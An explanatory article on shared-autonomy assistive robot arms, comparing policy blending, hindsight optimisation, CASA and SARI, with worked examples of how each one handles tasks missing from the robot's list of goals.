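# How assistive robots learn a user's goals from repeated use when no goals were specified in advance

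## Why assistive robots fail on tasks missing from their list

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, usually mounted on a wheelchair, that a person with a physical disability steers to reach, grasp and move things. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person using a joystick to steer such an arm towards a refrigerator it has never opened. The first few times, the person has to guide the whole motion of reaching for the door, gripping it and pulling it open. After some weeks and many openings, the arm should be able to do part of this by itself. Most assistive systems built by then could not learn to do this. Their software only helped with tasks that a designer had specified beforehand, so if opening the fridge was not among them, the robot's help did not improve however many times the person opened it.

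Users need a robot's help because steering an assistive arm by hand takes a lot of effort. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) worked with the Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm. Its hand has six degrees of freedom, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so the user must repeatedly press a button to switch between three modes. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews showing that people who own such arms generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

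### Sharing control between a person and a robot

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a robot's own actions jointly determine the robot's motion. It lies between full autonomy and direct teleoperation, where the person steers every part of the motion unaided. In their review of the field, *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to space robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to the early 1990s. They treat the two terms as interchangeable.

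A task is whatever the person wants done. Some tasks are goals, which are places or objects to reach, such as a cup. Others are skills, which are continuous motions that involve more than reaching the right spot, such as opening a drawer or pouring water.

Many systems combine the two sources of motion by a weighted average:

a = β·a_R + (1 − β)·a_H

Here a_H is the velocity the person commands with the joystick, a_R is the velocity the robot's software computes, and a is the velocity the arm carries out. The weight β, the robot share, runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot acts alone). Suppose the fridge is to the right and a cup is to the left. The person commands 10 cm/s to the right, while the software computes 10 cm/s to the left, towards the cup. With β = 0.3, the arm moves right at 7 − 3 = 4 cm/s, towards the fridge but more slowly than the person commanded. With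 β = 0.7, it moves left at 4 cm/s, although the person is still pushing the joystick towards the fridge. With β = 0.5, it stands still.

### Inferring the goal from the joystick

How well the robot assists therefore depends on how the software chooses a_R and β. The usual method is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) and then developed in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013).

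The robot starts with a list of candidate goals. The list may change from scene to scene. For example, the feeding robot that Javdani and colleagues built used a camera on its wrist to locate the bites of food on a plate. But the list has to be complete before the person starts to steer. After that, the robot only works out which of the listed goals the person has in mind.

The software scores each goal by the detour that the person's path would imply. The assumption is that people steer efficiently on the whole, with some noise, so that the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Cost can be something as simple as a measure of the path's length. For a goal G, the extra cost is

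C(start → now) + C*(now → G) − C*(start → G)

where C is the cost of the path that the person has taken so far and C* is the cost of the cheapest possible path. Someone who has followed the cheapest route to G has an extra cost of 0. In the simplest version of the method, the likelihood of the path, given that G is the goal, is proportional to e raised to minus the extra cost. Bayesian goal inference then turns likelihoods into probabilities:

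P(G | path) = P(path | G)·P(G) / Σ P(path | G′)·P(G′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal G′ on the list, and P(G) is the probability of the goal before the person moves. Suppose the path so far implies an extra cost of 0.5 for the cup and 2 for a plate. The likelihoods are then about 0.607 and 0.135. If both goals were equally probable at the start, the cup now has a probability of 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 0.82.

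Next, the software plans a route from the arm's current position to the most probable goal, and the first step of that route is a_R. Finally, it sets β in proportion to its confidence in the prediction. Confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal, or it can be based on distance. Dragan and Srinivasa used max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help. The cycle repeats for as long as the person steers.

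Wrong predictions slow people down even when the right goal is on the list. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students guide a robot to one of two objects on a table, and made the robot's initial prediction wrong in half of the tasks. Those tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average. The study also compared a timid setting, in which the robot never took full control, with an aggressive one, in which it took over once its confidence passed a threshold. They estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. When students moved against the robot, its confidence fell, and once they came closer to the right object, the prediction switched to it. They could not have corrected the robot this way if the right object had been missing from the list.

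Goal inference and blending are still common. Hagenow and colleagues counted 195 papers on shared control from three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024, including 32 whose methods blend inputs and 22 whose methods infer intents or goals. The yearly number of goal-inference papers rose from one to seven over the period.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Policy blending gives little help until one goal seems much more likely than the others. Javdani and colleagues measured this delay in a feeding task, in which people steered a fork to one of three bites of food. The robot's confidence in one goal took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold for assisting, and the robot assisted only 31% of the time.

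Their alternative does not wait for a single prediction. It treats the goal as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when some of the situation is out of view. The software keeps a probability p(g) for every goal g on the list, which it updates by Bayes' rule as before, and looks for the action with the lowest expected cost over all of them:

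Q(a) = Σ p(g)·Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the total future cost if the robot takes action a now and the goal turns out to be g. Computing an exact solution is infeasible for an arm that moves continuously, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. A robot that plans this way never moves just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person continually supplies information through the joystick.

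A small example shows how this method differs from policy blending. Suppose the arm can go forward, which leaves 4 seconds of work for either of two bites, or turn left, which leaves 3 seconds for the left bite and 7 for the right. If the person is equally likely to want either bite, the expected remaining time is 4 seconds after going forward and 5 after turning left, so the arm goes forward and makes progress before the goal is clear. Once the left bite has a probability of 0.9, the expected time after turning left is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4 seconds, so the arm turns left. The arm adds this action to the person's own command, so the method does not need β.

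This works well for goals on the list. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, 23 able-bodied participants positioned the fork faster with the new method than with policy blending or direct teleoperation, and they preferred it to blending. In a simpler grasping study with ten people, participants were faster and used the joystick less, but they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

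### What happens when the true goal is absent

Both methods use Bayes' rule to divide each goal's likelihood by the total over the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 even when the person's goal isn't on the list.

Take a list with two entries, a cup and a plate, and a person who heads for the fridge. Suppose the path implies an extra cost of about 13.8 for the cup and 20.7 for the plate, which gives likelihoods of 10^-6 and 10^-9. On this scale, someone who had taken the cheapest route to the cup would score 1, so neither goal comes anywhere near explaining the input. Yet with equal starting probabilities,

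P(cup) = 10^-6 / (10^-6 + 10^-9) ≈ 0.999

The cup is a very poor explanation, but it is a thousand times better than the plate, and dividing by the total preserves only that ratio. If the list had included the fridge, with a likelihood close to 1, the cup's probability would have been about one in a million.

A policy-blending robot that sets β by probability now takes almost complete control and moves to the cup. Hindsight optimisation also fails, because it uses the same probabilities. It gives the cup's cost a weight of 0.999 and the plate's a weight of 0.001, and its sum has no term for the fridge. The method is good at acting when the goal is uncertain, but here the calculated probabilities leave almost no uncertainty. If they had been more even, the arm would have moved to whatever position suited the cup and the plate on average, which still would not help with the fridge.

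Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed this failure on a simulated seven-joint arm. The robot's list held two goals, and the team fed in an ideal path to a third that was not on it. The probability of one listed goal soon went to 1. The researchers had set the robot's share of control to (n·P − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of listed goals and P is the probability of the most likely one. This share is 0 when all goals are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so the simulated user ended up with no control. They argue that any other rule that depends only on these probabilities would have led the robot to try to help with the wrong goal in much the same way.

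Setting confidence by distance is somewhat safer, since a robot far from every listed goal stays out of the way. It still fails when the person's route passes close to one of them. In both of the unlisted tasks that Zurek and colleagues tried, the robot took over near the listed goal and the operator had to fight it. They also report, as an anecdote from a study with 11 people, that when participants wanted to pour from a cup, this kind of help pushed them to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. The robot still looked efficient on one of the measures because its motion was smooth.

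Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a similar failure on a real robot arm in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*. They gave a policy-blending robot a list of goals containing a notepad and a tape measure, and a user then tried to open a drawer next to the notepad. Because the drawer and the notepad lay in roughly the same direction, the user's early commands fitted the notepad, and the robot increased both the notepad's probability and its own share of control. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept steering towards the notepad, and the opposing commands left the arm stuck. The same user opened the drawer without assistance.

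Jonnavittula and Losey chose this single run to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such deadlocks occur. Dragan and Srinivasa proved in 2012 that blending cannot trap a user permanently unless the robot opposes every possible command with exactly the weight that cancels it. The deadlock is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees that some movement of the joystick will free the arm, but not that the arm can then go where the person wants.

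Other kinds of shared autonomy don't use a list of goals but still fail on unexpected tasks. In some, the robot learns a particular task from demonstrations recorded in advance, then translates joystick inputs into motions that suit that task. Others override inputs that score badly on a learned measure of success. Jonnavittula and colleagues point out that these constraints help as long as the person sticks to the expected tasks. When the person wants to do something else, the robot changes commands that were already right.

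Repeating a missing task does not help these systems learn it. They use the person's commands to choose among the tasks already on the list and then discard the commands, so the next attempt at the fridge starts from the same list. Two methods from 2021 make further use of the commands. Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), from Zurek and colleagues, detects that the list is insufficient and adds the missing task. Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction (SARI), from Jonnavittula and Losey, keeps no list and learns from recordings of past use. It assumes that people repeat their everyday tasks.

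### Learning from what the person does

Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions, to reproduce the actions a person took in recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer collects pairs of situation and action and fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. When the model runs by itself, a small mistake brings the robot into a position that no demonstration covers, the next prediction is worse, and errors cascade, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner got into, and the developer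 adds these pairs to all the earlier data and retrains. After a few rounds the data include the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as the method's main advantage. DAgger requires an expert to stay available, but this is less of a burden for an assistive arm because the user is the expert and is already steering it.

Imitation removes the need for a designer to write down goals, but it doesn't determine which recorded task the person is currently doing, or what the robot should do when the task was never recorded.

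The second problem involves two kinds of "new" task, unlisted and unseen. An unlisted task is one that no designer specified, though the robot may since have recorded the person doing it. An unseen task is one for which the robot has no data. On the first day, opening the fridge is both. After the person has used the robot to open it six times, and the robot has stored the joystick commands and arm positions, the task is still unlisted but no longer unseen. This makes no difference to a robot with a fixed list, but a robot that learns should help with the recorded task and give control back on an unseen one.

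Jonnavittula and Losey use "new" both for tasks the robot has never recorded and for tasks it has recorded several times. In one of their simulations, the new task is reaching for a can, and the robot has no recording of it. They say the robot cannot assist with this task, and they test only whether it stays out of the user's way. In their study with people, the new tasks are reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. Participants did each task nine times, and the robot's models were retrained after every three trials, so by the last three trials the robot had already recorded the "new" drawer task six times.

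## Noticing that a goal is missing and adding it to the list

Bayesian goal inference ranks the goals on a list even when none of them explains what the person is doing. A robot using CASA checks for this by estimating how well each known task fits the person's commands, and it leaves the person in control when none fits. It can then learn the missing task from demonstrations.

### Describing every task as a cost function

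CASA stores each task as a cost function, which assigns every possible trajectory a number that is lower the better the trajectory does the task. For reaching a cup, Zurek and colleagues suggest summing the distance to the cup over all time steps. A cost function for pouring is harder to write down, so it can be a neural network that the robot trains on examples. Because goals and skills are both stored as cost functions, the robot can keep them in one list and compare them.

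As in policy blending, the model assumes that people tend to choose low-cost trajectories, but it has an extra parameter, κ:

P(ξ | task, κ) = e^(−κ·C(ξ)) / ∫ e^(−κ·C(ξ′)) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory, C(ξ) is its cost, and the integral runs over all the trajectories the person could have taken. The fit κ sets how strongly the person favours low-cost trajectories. If two trajectories differ in cost by 1, they are equally likely when κ = 0, but the lower-cost one is 2.7 times as likely when κ = 1 and 148 times as likely when κ = 5.

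Earlier methods usually fixed κ at 1. They assumed that the person was pursuing something on the list and steering with a normal amount of noise. CASA estimates κ for each task from the commands so far. If κ is high, the task explains the commands well. If it is close to 0, the person might as well be moving at random as far as that task is concerned. (Zurek and colleagues write this number as β, but κ avoids confusion with the robot share.)

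### Deriving the estimate

While the person is still steering, the robot has only part of a trajectory to go on. Computing its exact probability would require integrals over every possible motion of the arm, which is infeasible. CASA uses Laplace's method, which approximates each integral from the shape of the cost function around the cheapest trajectory. Leaving out factors that do not depend on κ, the result is

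P(path so far | task, κ) ∝ κ^(tk/2) · e^(−κS)

- t is the number of time steps so far.
- k is the number of dimensions of an action, such as 3 for a hand that moves along three axes.
- S is the suboptimality of the path, which is the same extra cost over the cheapest route that policy blending uses.

The two factors pull κ in opposite directions. The first gets larger as κ rises, because a consistent person has fewer plausible trajectories, so each has a higher probability. The second gets smaller, because a very consistent person would be unlikely to make a detour.

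CASA also starts with a mild assumption that κ is low, in the form of a prior probability proportional to e^(−λκ), where λ is a constant that the designer chooses. Multiplying the likelihood by this prior and taking the logarithm gives

(tk/2)·ln κ − κ(λ + S) + constant

This expression is highest where its slope, tk/(2κ) − (λ + S), equals zero. Solving for κ gives the estimate:

κ = tk / (2(λ + S))

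The t in the numerator allows for the small errors that everyone makes. These add up over time, so a suboptimality that would look bad after two seconds may be normal after twenty. The constant λ prevents a perfect path, with S = 0, from producing an infinite κ. It also makes the robot cautious at the start, when t is small, because κ can never exceed tk/(2λ).

### Turning the fit into a share of control

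The robot uses Bayes' rule, with each task's own κ, to pick the most probable task, and it plans a_R for that task as in policy blending. The robot share then depends on how well the chosen task fits:

β = max(0, 1 − 1/κ)

The person keeps the rest, which is 1/κ, or all of the control if κ is 1 or less.

Suppose the person has steered for t = 20 steps in k = 3 dimensions, so tk = 60. If λ + S is 6 for the cup, then κ = 60/12 = 5, so the person keeps 20% of the control and the robot takes 80%. If λ + S is 60, then κ = 60/120 = 0.5, and the person keeps all the control. The robot helps only when λ + S is below 30.

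This rule avoids the failure caused by dividing each goal's score by the total for all listed goals. Suppose the person is heading for the fridge, which is not on the list, and λ + S is 60 for the cup and 90 for a plate. A robot that sets its share of control by probability would give the cup a probability near 1 and take over. In CASA, κ is 0.5 for the cup and 0.33 for the plate, so the robot's share is 0. The cup's κ depends only on the cup's cost function, so it would still be 0.5 if the plate were removed or fifty other wrong goals were added.

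A low κ for one task only suggests that the person is doing something else. If κ is below a threshold ε for every task on the list, the robot treats the list as incomplete and asks the person to teach it the missing task.

### Learning the new cost function

The person teaches the task by directly teleoperating the robot through it a few times. CASA then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the cost function that the person's behaviour seems to minimise. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, does not estimate what the person was trying to achieve.

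Zurek and colleagues represent the unknown cost as a neural network. In each round of training, the robot generates trajectories that are close to the best possible under the current version of the network, and compares them with the demonstrations. The gradient that guides the training is

(average of ∇C over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇C over the robot's trajectories)

where ∇C is the direction in which changing the network's parameters would increase a trajectory's cost the fastest. Moving the parameters against this gradient makes the demonstrations cheaper and the robot's own trajectories more expensive. For example, an early version of the network might give a low cost to trajectories that stop in front of the fridge. The robot would generate trajectories like that, but the person's demonstrations go on to grip the handle and pull. Training would therefore raise the cost of stopping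 early. Once the robot's trajectories resemble the demonstrations, the two averages roughly cancel out and the network stops changing.

The robot then adds the new cost function to the list. The next time the person steers towards the fridge, the robot computes κ for opening it in the same way as for the cup. Zurek and colleagues note that other ways of learning a task could work too. If a task were stored as a policy, for instance, the robot could measure fit in a similar way, using how probable the person's actions are under that policy.

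### The expert case study

Zurek and colleagues first tested CASA with expert input on a simulated JACO assistive arm. Six keys moved the hand along three axes and two keys rotated it. The software updated its estimates twice per second.

The robot's list contained a green goal and a purple goal. The three tasks were reaching the green goal, reaching a red goal that was not on the list, and pouring from a cup at a location that was also not on the list. The team mainly compared its method with a form of policy blending that set the robot's share of control by distance. For the red goal, the team also compared three rules for setting that share.

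| Basis of the robot share | Formula | Result on the way to the red goal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the predicted goal | max(0, 1 − d/D) | The robot took over near the green goal |
| Probability of the predicted goal | (nP − 1)/(n − 1) | The share soon went to 1 |
| Fit of the predicted goal | max(0, 1 − 1/κ) | The share stayed at 0 |

When the expert steered to the green goal, κ rose steadily for that goal and stayed low for the purple one, and the robot gradually took more control. Both this method and distance-based blending reached the goal smoothly. On the way to the red goal, κ was slightly higher for green than for purple, because green was closer to the path, but neither was high enough for the robot to intervene. The result for pouring was almost identical, and the expert completed the task with full control.

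The robot then learned the two missing tasks from demonstrations. When the team repeated each task, κ for that task rose as the robot observed more of the motion, and the robot contributed more.

The comparison is fair to the older methods because the main baseline was the safer distance rule. But the case study used only three tasks, a simulator and skilled input, so it mainly shows that the mechanism works when the commands are clean. The team's user study and later tests by others are needed to judge how well it works with ordinary users.

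### Where the idea came from

Models of human decision-making traditionally use κ to measure how rational a person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes using it instead to measure how good the robot's model is. Someone who appears to walk irrationally probably has a goal or sees an obstacle that the model leaves out.

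Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to fly past. One version of the drone's software estimated κ continuously, and two others fixed it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the version that estimated κ generally kept farther from them and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the drone's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated κ was several seconds faster.

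A drone only has to avoid the person, whereas an assistive robot has to work out what the person wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to this second problem. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can consider for a person's behaviour, and it is misspecified if the true explanation is not in it, as when the fridge is missing from a list of goals. Bobu and colleagues pointed out that even methods that track uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct assume that one of them is.

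In their example, a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes it away from her body. The robot's model includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. The push happens to change the cup's height as well, so an ordinary learning robot wrongly concludes that it should carry cups closer to the table. To prevent this, they estimated the fit of each correction as

κ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

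where u is the person's push and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the height by the same amount. Pushing sideways is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so κ is low and the robot learns little from it. CASA's formula has the same structure, with the wasted cost of a path in place of the wasted effort of a push.

Twelve people then corrected a real JACO arm in four tasks. When they corrected something outside the robot's model, the robot that estimated κ got significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push. When the model did include what they were correcting, the two robots did not differ significantly. The participants were few and mostly technical, so these results may not hold for other users.

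When κ was low, this robot largely ignored the push and kept its earlier estimate of what the person wanted. CASA instead carries out the person's commands in full in that case and withholds its own, which makes more sense for someone who is steering the arm through a whole task.

### When the fit is misleading

A person who steers badly towards a known goal can look like a person with a new one, because both produce high suboptimality and a low κ. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that CASA tolerates some clumsiness but may mistake a known task for a new one when the operator's input is very noisy. The operator would then lose the robot's help and might have to teach it a task already on the list.

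Even when the person is not clumsy, a low κ may mean that the right task is on the list but its cost function does not match how people do it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup close to the table. The cost function added up the cup's distance to the table over the whole path, so the ideal motion was to go straight down and then stay low. Most people lowered the cup gradually because it felt more natural. The robot could not clearly identify the objective from one of these demonstrations alone, but it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people behave.

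The opposite error is a high κ for the wrong task. In another test in the same paper, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot's model did not cover. From one starting position, κ was correctly low for every hypothesis. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot assigned a high κ to avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this kind of error their biggest limitation. The more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more likely it is that one of them fits a given motion by accident, and only more varied data can rule it out. This implies that CASA could have more trouble detecting new tasks as its list grows. In a later controlled comparison, CASA's confidence in known tasks stayed high while people were doing new ones.

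CASA can also be slow to give control back when someone changes direction. Its formula covers the whole path since the start, whereas the drone software of Fisac and colleagues gradually gave less weight to old observations. In the earlier example, λ + S was 6 and κ was 5 after 20 steps. If the person then turns towards the fridge and adds 1.5 to the suboptimality at each step, after 20 more steps λ + S is 36 and κ is 120/72, or about 1.7. The robot still has 40% of the control and uses it to move towards the cup, although someone who had steered towards the fridge in this way from the start would have full control.

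### The work of maintaining a list

The designer has to set the threshold ε high enough that the robot detects new tasks, but low enough that it doesn't request unnecessary teaching. The choice is harder because κ has no absolute scale. Multiplying a cost function by 100 and dividing κ by 100 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres, for example, would make S 100 times as large, and a κ of 5 could fall far below 1 even though the person had steered in the same way.

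In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues dealt with this by giving every cost function's weights the same overall size, and they recommended using a few simulated trajectories to set the threshold. CASA's list can mix simple distances with neural networks, so its designer has to make sure that a κ of 1 means about the same for each.

Computation grows with the list as well, though only linearly. At each update, the robot must plan the optimal trajectory for finishing every task from the arm's current position. With ten tasks and two updates per second, it must plan 20 trajectories per second. Zurek and colleagues note that a computer can plan for all the tasks in parallel.

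The user's main burden is teaching. Jonnavittula and colleagues object that methods like CASA separate learning from assistance, so a robot that finds no matching task stops helping while the person demonstrates the task, and resumes only at a later interaction. In their experiments, each CASA model took over eight hours to train, compared with under ten minutes for their own method, SARI. These times come from SARI's developers and depend on how they implemented CASA. But with training that slow, a person who taught the arm to open the fridge at breakfast would still have to control it without assistance at lunch.

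## Learning tasks from repeated use without any list

A robot using SARI records every interaction, whether or not it is helping, and retrains on all its recordings between uses, so it needs no separate teaching sessions. Jonnavittula and Losey introduced the algorithm in 2021, and Jonnavittula and colleagues kept its main parts in a longer paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

The software consists of three small neural networks. An encoder summarises the user's behaviour so far as a point z, which represents the task. A policy computes the robot's action from z and the arm's current state. A discriminator estimates how familiar the user's behaviour is, and its output sets the robot share β.

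In the example below, a user's robot arm already has recordings of reaching for a cup on the left, and the user now wants to open a fridge on the right. Both papers use the fridge only as an illustration, but the example follows the 2021 study's schedule of retraining after every three attempts.

### The first three interactions

The first time the user steers towards the fridge, the robot has no recording of the task. If the discriminator works as intended, β stays near 0 and the user steers the whole way. Meanwhile the software stores the sequence

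τ = {(s¹, a_H¹), (s², a_H²), …, (s^T, a_H^T)}

where s^t is the state of the robot at time step t and a_H^t is the user's command at that step. In the basic version, the state is the position of every joint and the command is the joint velocity that matches the joystick input. Depending on the task, the team also recorded the position of the hand, the state of the gripper, and whether the controls were set to move or rotate the hand. The gripper's state is useful for a fridge door, because the arm should pull on the handle only once the fingers have closed around it. The joystick could also be a sip-and-puff device or a brain-computer interface, since the algorithm only needs a commanded motion.

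The recording contains no task name, goal position or score for success. The software still needs the start and end of each interaction, which Jonnavittula and colleagues list among the robot's inputs. An experimenter can mark these points in a laboratory, but at home the user might have to press a button.

The recording also doesn't include the position of the fridge, because all the entries describe the arm or its controls. This works if the fridge is always in the same place relative to the base of the arm. But if the arm is mounted on a wheelchair and the user parks 20 cm further to the left one morning, the same joint positions would put the hand 20 cm to the left of the handle.

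Replaying an old recording would not be enough even with a fixed base, because the user never repeats a task in exactly the same way. If the hand starts 5 cm lower than last time, the same velocities will take it to a point about 5 cm below the handle. The robot therefore has to learn a rule that also works from nearby positions. It learns this rule after the third interaction, when it has three recordings of the fridge and the older ones of the cup.

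### Learning to recognise and replicate the task

The encoder takes the states and commands so far and outputs a probability distribution over a latent space. Each point z in this space is a list of numbers the network uses as an internal summary. Jonnavittula and Losey compare the encoder to Bayesian goal inference because both produce a distribution over what the person may want. However, the encoder's points get their meaning from training.

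The policy then computes the robot's action:

a_R = π(s, z)

The software trains the encoder and the policy together. It takes a snippet from the start of a recording, up to step k − 1, and the encoder turns this snippet into z. The policy receives z and the state at step k, and predicts the user's next command. The training loss is the average of

‖a_H^k − π(s^k, z)‖²

over the snippets and over the values of z that the encoder considers probable. This is the squared difference between the command the user gave and the action the policy would have taken.

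No one has to label the recordings, because each one already includes the command that came after each snippet. A recording of 200 time steps provides 199 snippets, so three such recordings of the fridge provide 597 training examples.

This training also makes z encode information about the task. For example, the arm may pass through the same position on the way to the cup and on the way to the fridge, with a next command of 10 cm/s to the left in one recording and 10 cm/s to the right in the other. If the policy receives only the position, its best prediction is the average, 0, and the squared error is 100 in both cases. If the encoder gives the two histories different values of z, the policy can predict both commands with no error. Training therefore favors different values of z for histories that lead to different commands.

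The resulting values of z do not always match what a person would call a task. Two tasks that start the same way can share a value of z until their paths diverge. A user who sometimes approaches the handle from above and sometimes from below may produce two values for one task.

Because the policy imitates its user, it also learns that person's preferred route. Jonnavittula and colleagues give the example of one person who moves straight to a cup and another who takes a longer route to avoid obstacles. A policy-blending robot usually plans its own route to the predicted goal, so it would plan the same route for both people. But SARI's loss measures only how closely the robot matches the user, not whether the door opens. If the user usually overshoots the handle and comes back, the policy will tend to copy the overshoot.

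### Learning when to return control

The policy outputs an action for any input, even when the user is doing something the robot has never recorded. The discriminator has to determine how much of that action the arm should carry out.

The software trains the discriminator using the recordings as examples of familiar behaviour. It creates examples of unfamiliar behaviour by deforming copies of the recordings with a small simulated force, which changes the start, end and shape of each path. This takes none of the user's time, and nobody has to guess what the user might want to do in future.

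While the user is steering, the discriminator scores the current behaviour, and a softmax function converts its output into a robot share between 0 and 1. Suppose the discriminator gives a score of 2 for "recorded" and 0 for "deformed". The share is then

β = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

If the scores are reversed, β is about 0.12. The robot then blends a_R and a_H with this weight, as in policy blending. A designer can cap β so that the user always keeps some control.

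### From the fourth interaction to the seventh

On the fourth attempt, the user pushes the joystick to the right at 10 cm/s. In the three recordings, the hand also rose slightly at this point because the handle is higher than the starting position, so the policy outputs 10 cm/s to the right and 4 cm/s upwards. If β is 0.3, the arm moves right at 10 cm/s and up at 1.2 cm/s. The user still does most of the steering but has less height to correct.

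The software also records this interaction, storing the user's command rather than the blended motion that the arm carried out. If the robot's contribution takes the hand too low and the user pushes upwards, the recording includes that correction and the position where it was needed. SARI therefore gets the same kind of data as DAgger, but only while the user keeps steering, since letting go of the joystick leaves no useful commands to learn from.

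After the sixth interaction, the software retrains all three networks on the whole dataset. The dataset still includes the cup recordings, so the networks continue to train on the older task while they learn the new one.

On the seventh attempt, the user's first commands resemble those in six earlier recordings. The encoder outputs values of z close to those for the fridge, and the discriminator gives a high score. If β rises to 0.8, the robot now adds an upward motion of 3.2 cm/s to the same push to the right, then does most of the reaching and pulling. If the user then steers into the fridge for a jar on a shelf the arm has never visited, β should fall back towards 0.

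The user never told the robot that there was a new task, and the robot did not have separate phases for learning and helping. A designer who wants the arm to be useful on the first day can add recordings made in advance, as with the cup, and the algorithm treats them like the user's own.

### Storage and computing needs

Jonnavittula and colleagues use fully connected networks, in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their best results came from an encoder with five hidden layers and a policy and discriminator with four each. They report that the saved models take up 42.7 kB, enough for about 10,700 four-byte numbers. They ran most of their experiments on a PC without a graphics processor.

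With so few recordings, the team also had to expand the training data, so they made five copies of each sample and added a little random noise to each copy. The 597 examples from the first three attempts at the fridge would become 3,582. The noisy copies train the networks to treat slightly different motions as the same task, while the deformed copies train the discriminator to exclude more distorted ones. The designer has to choose the amount of noise and the strength of the deforming force, which affect how much variation the robot tolerates before it returns control.

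Each interaction takes up 72 kB, so someone who uses the arm 20 times a day would produce 1.44 MB of recordings a day, or about 526 MB a year. Storage is not a serious obstacle, but retraining could become one. A year's use would produce 7,300 recordings, far more than any participant in the studies provided. SARI trained in under ten minutes on those much smaller datasets. A robot in daily use might have to discard old recordings or train on a sample of them.

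A single model may also be too small for everything a person does at home. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest training separate models for different contexts, such as cooking and dining, and having the robot choose between them based on the situation. Each dataset would be smaller, but the designer would have to specify the contexts or find a way for the robot to learn them. The dining model would not have been trained on a task that the user had done only while cooking.

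### Whether the robot's own motion can confirm its guess

Shared autonomy can create a feedback loop in which the robot predicts a goal, moves the arm towards it, and then treats that movement as evidence that the person wants that goal. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that SARI avoids this problem because the encoder receives the human's commands but not the robot's. In the longer paper, Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that the robot cannot infer a task from its own behaviour.

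This is only partly right. The encoder never receives a_R directly, but it does receive the state of the arm at each step, and the state depends on the blended action:

s^(t+1) = s^t + Δt·(β·a_R + (1 − β)·a_H)

Here Δt is the length of a time step. Suppose the user wants a jar that is straight ahead and pushes the joystick forward at 10 cm/s, while the policy outputs 10 cm/s to the right, towards the fridge. If β stays at 0.6 for two seconds, the hand ends up 8 cm forward and 12 cm to the right. Without the robot's contribution, it would be 20 cm straight ahead. The encoder receives the correct commands, but with positions that occurred in the recordings only on the way to the fridge. If the network relies more on positions than on commands, the robot's own motion will make the fridge seem more likely.

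The user's reaction can break this loop. Someone who notices the arm drifting will probably push left, and a leftward command near the fridge is evidence that the fridge is not the goal. The loop is more dangerous when the user reacts slowly, or gives only brief commands and waits to see what happens. The discriminator can also interrupt the loop by lowering β, although its input also includes the arm's position.

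So the design removes the most direct form of self-confirmation but leaves an indirect one. The experiments in the two papers do not isolate the effect of the indirect form. One way to test this would be to give the encoder the positions the arm would have reached from the user's commands alone and see whether its predictions change.

### Measuring familiarity one moment at a time

In the general description of SARI, the discriminator receives the whole interaction so far, but Jonnavittula and colleagues gave it only the most recent state and command in their experiments.

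This simplification lets SARI respond faster because its discriminator, unlike CASA's fit, doesn't use the earlier motion. If the user turns away from the fridge and the new command is unfamiliar at that position, β can fall at the next time step.

The discriminator cannot detect a new task if each pair of state and command resembles one it was trained on. Suppose the user wants to open a cupboard above the fridge, and begins with the same push to the right from the same starting position as in the fridge recordings. Every pair in the first second matches those recordings, so β rises. The robot can then usefully help with the shared part of the route, but the discriminator provides no basis for returning control until the user does something that it doesn't recognise at that position.

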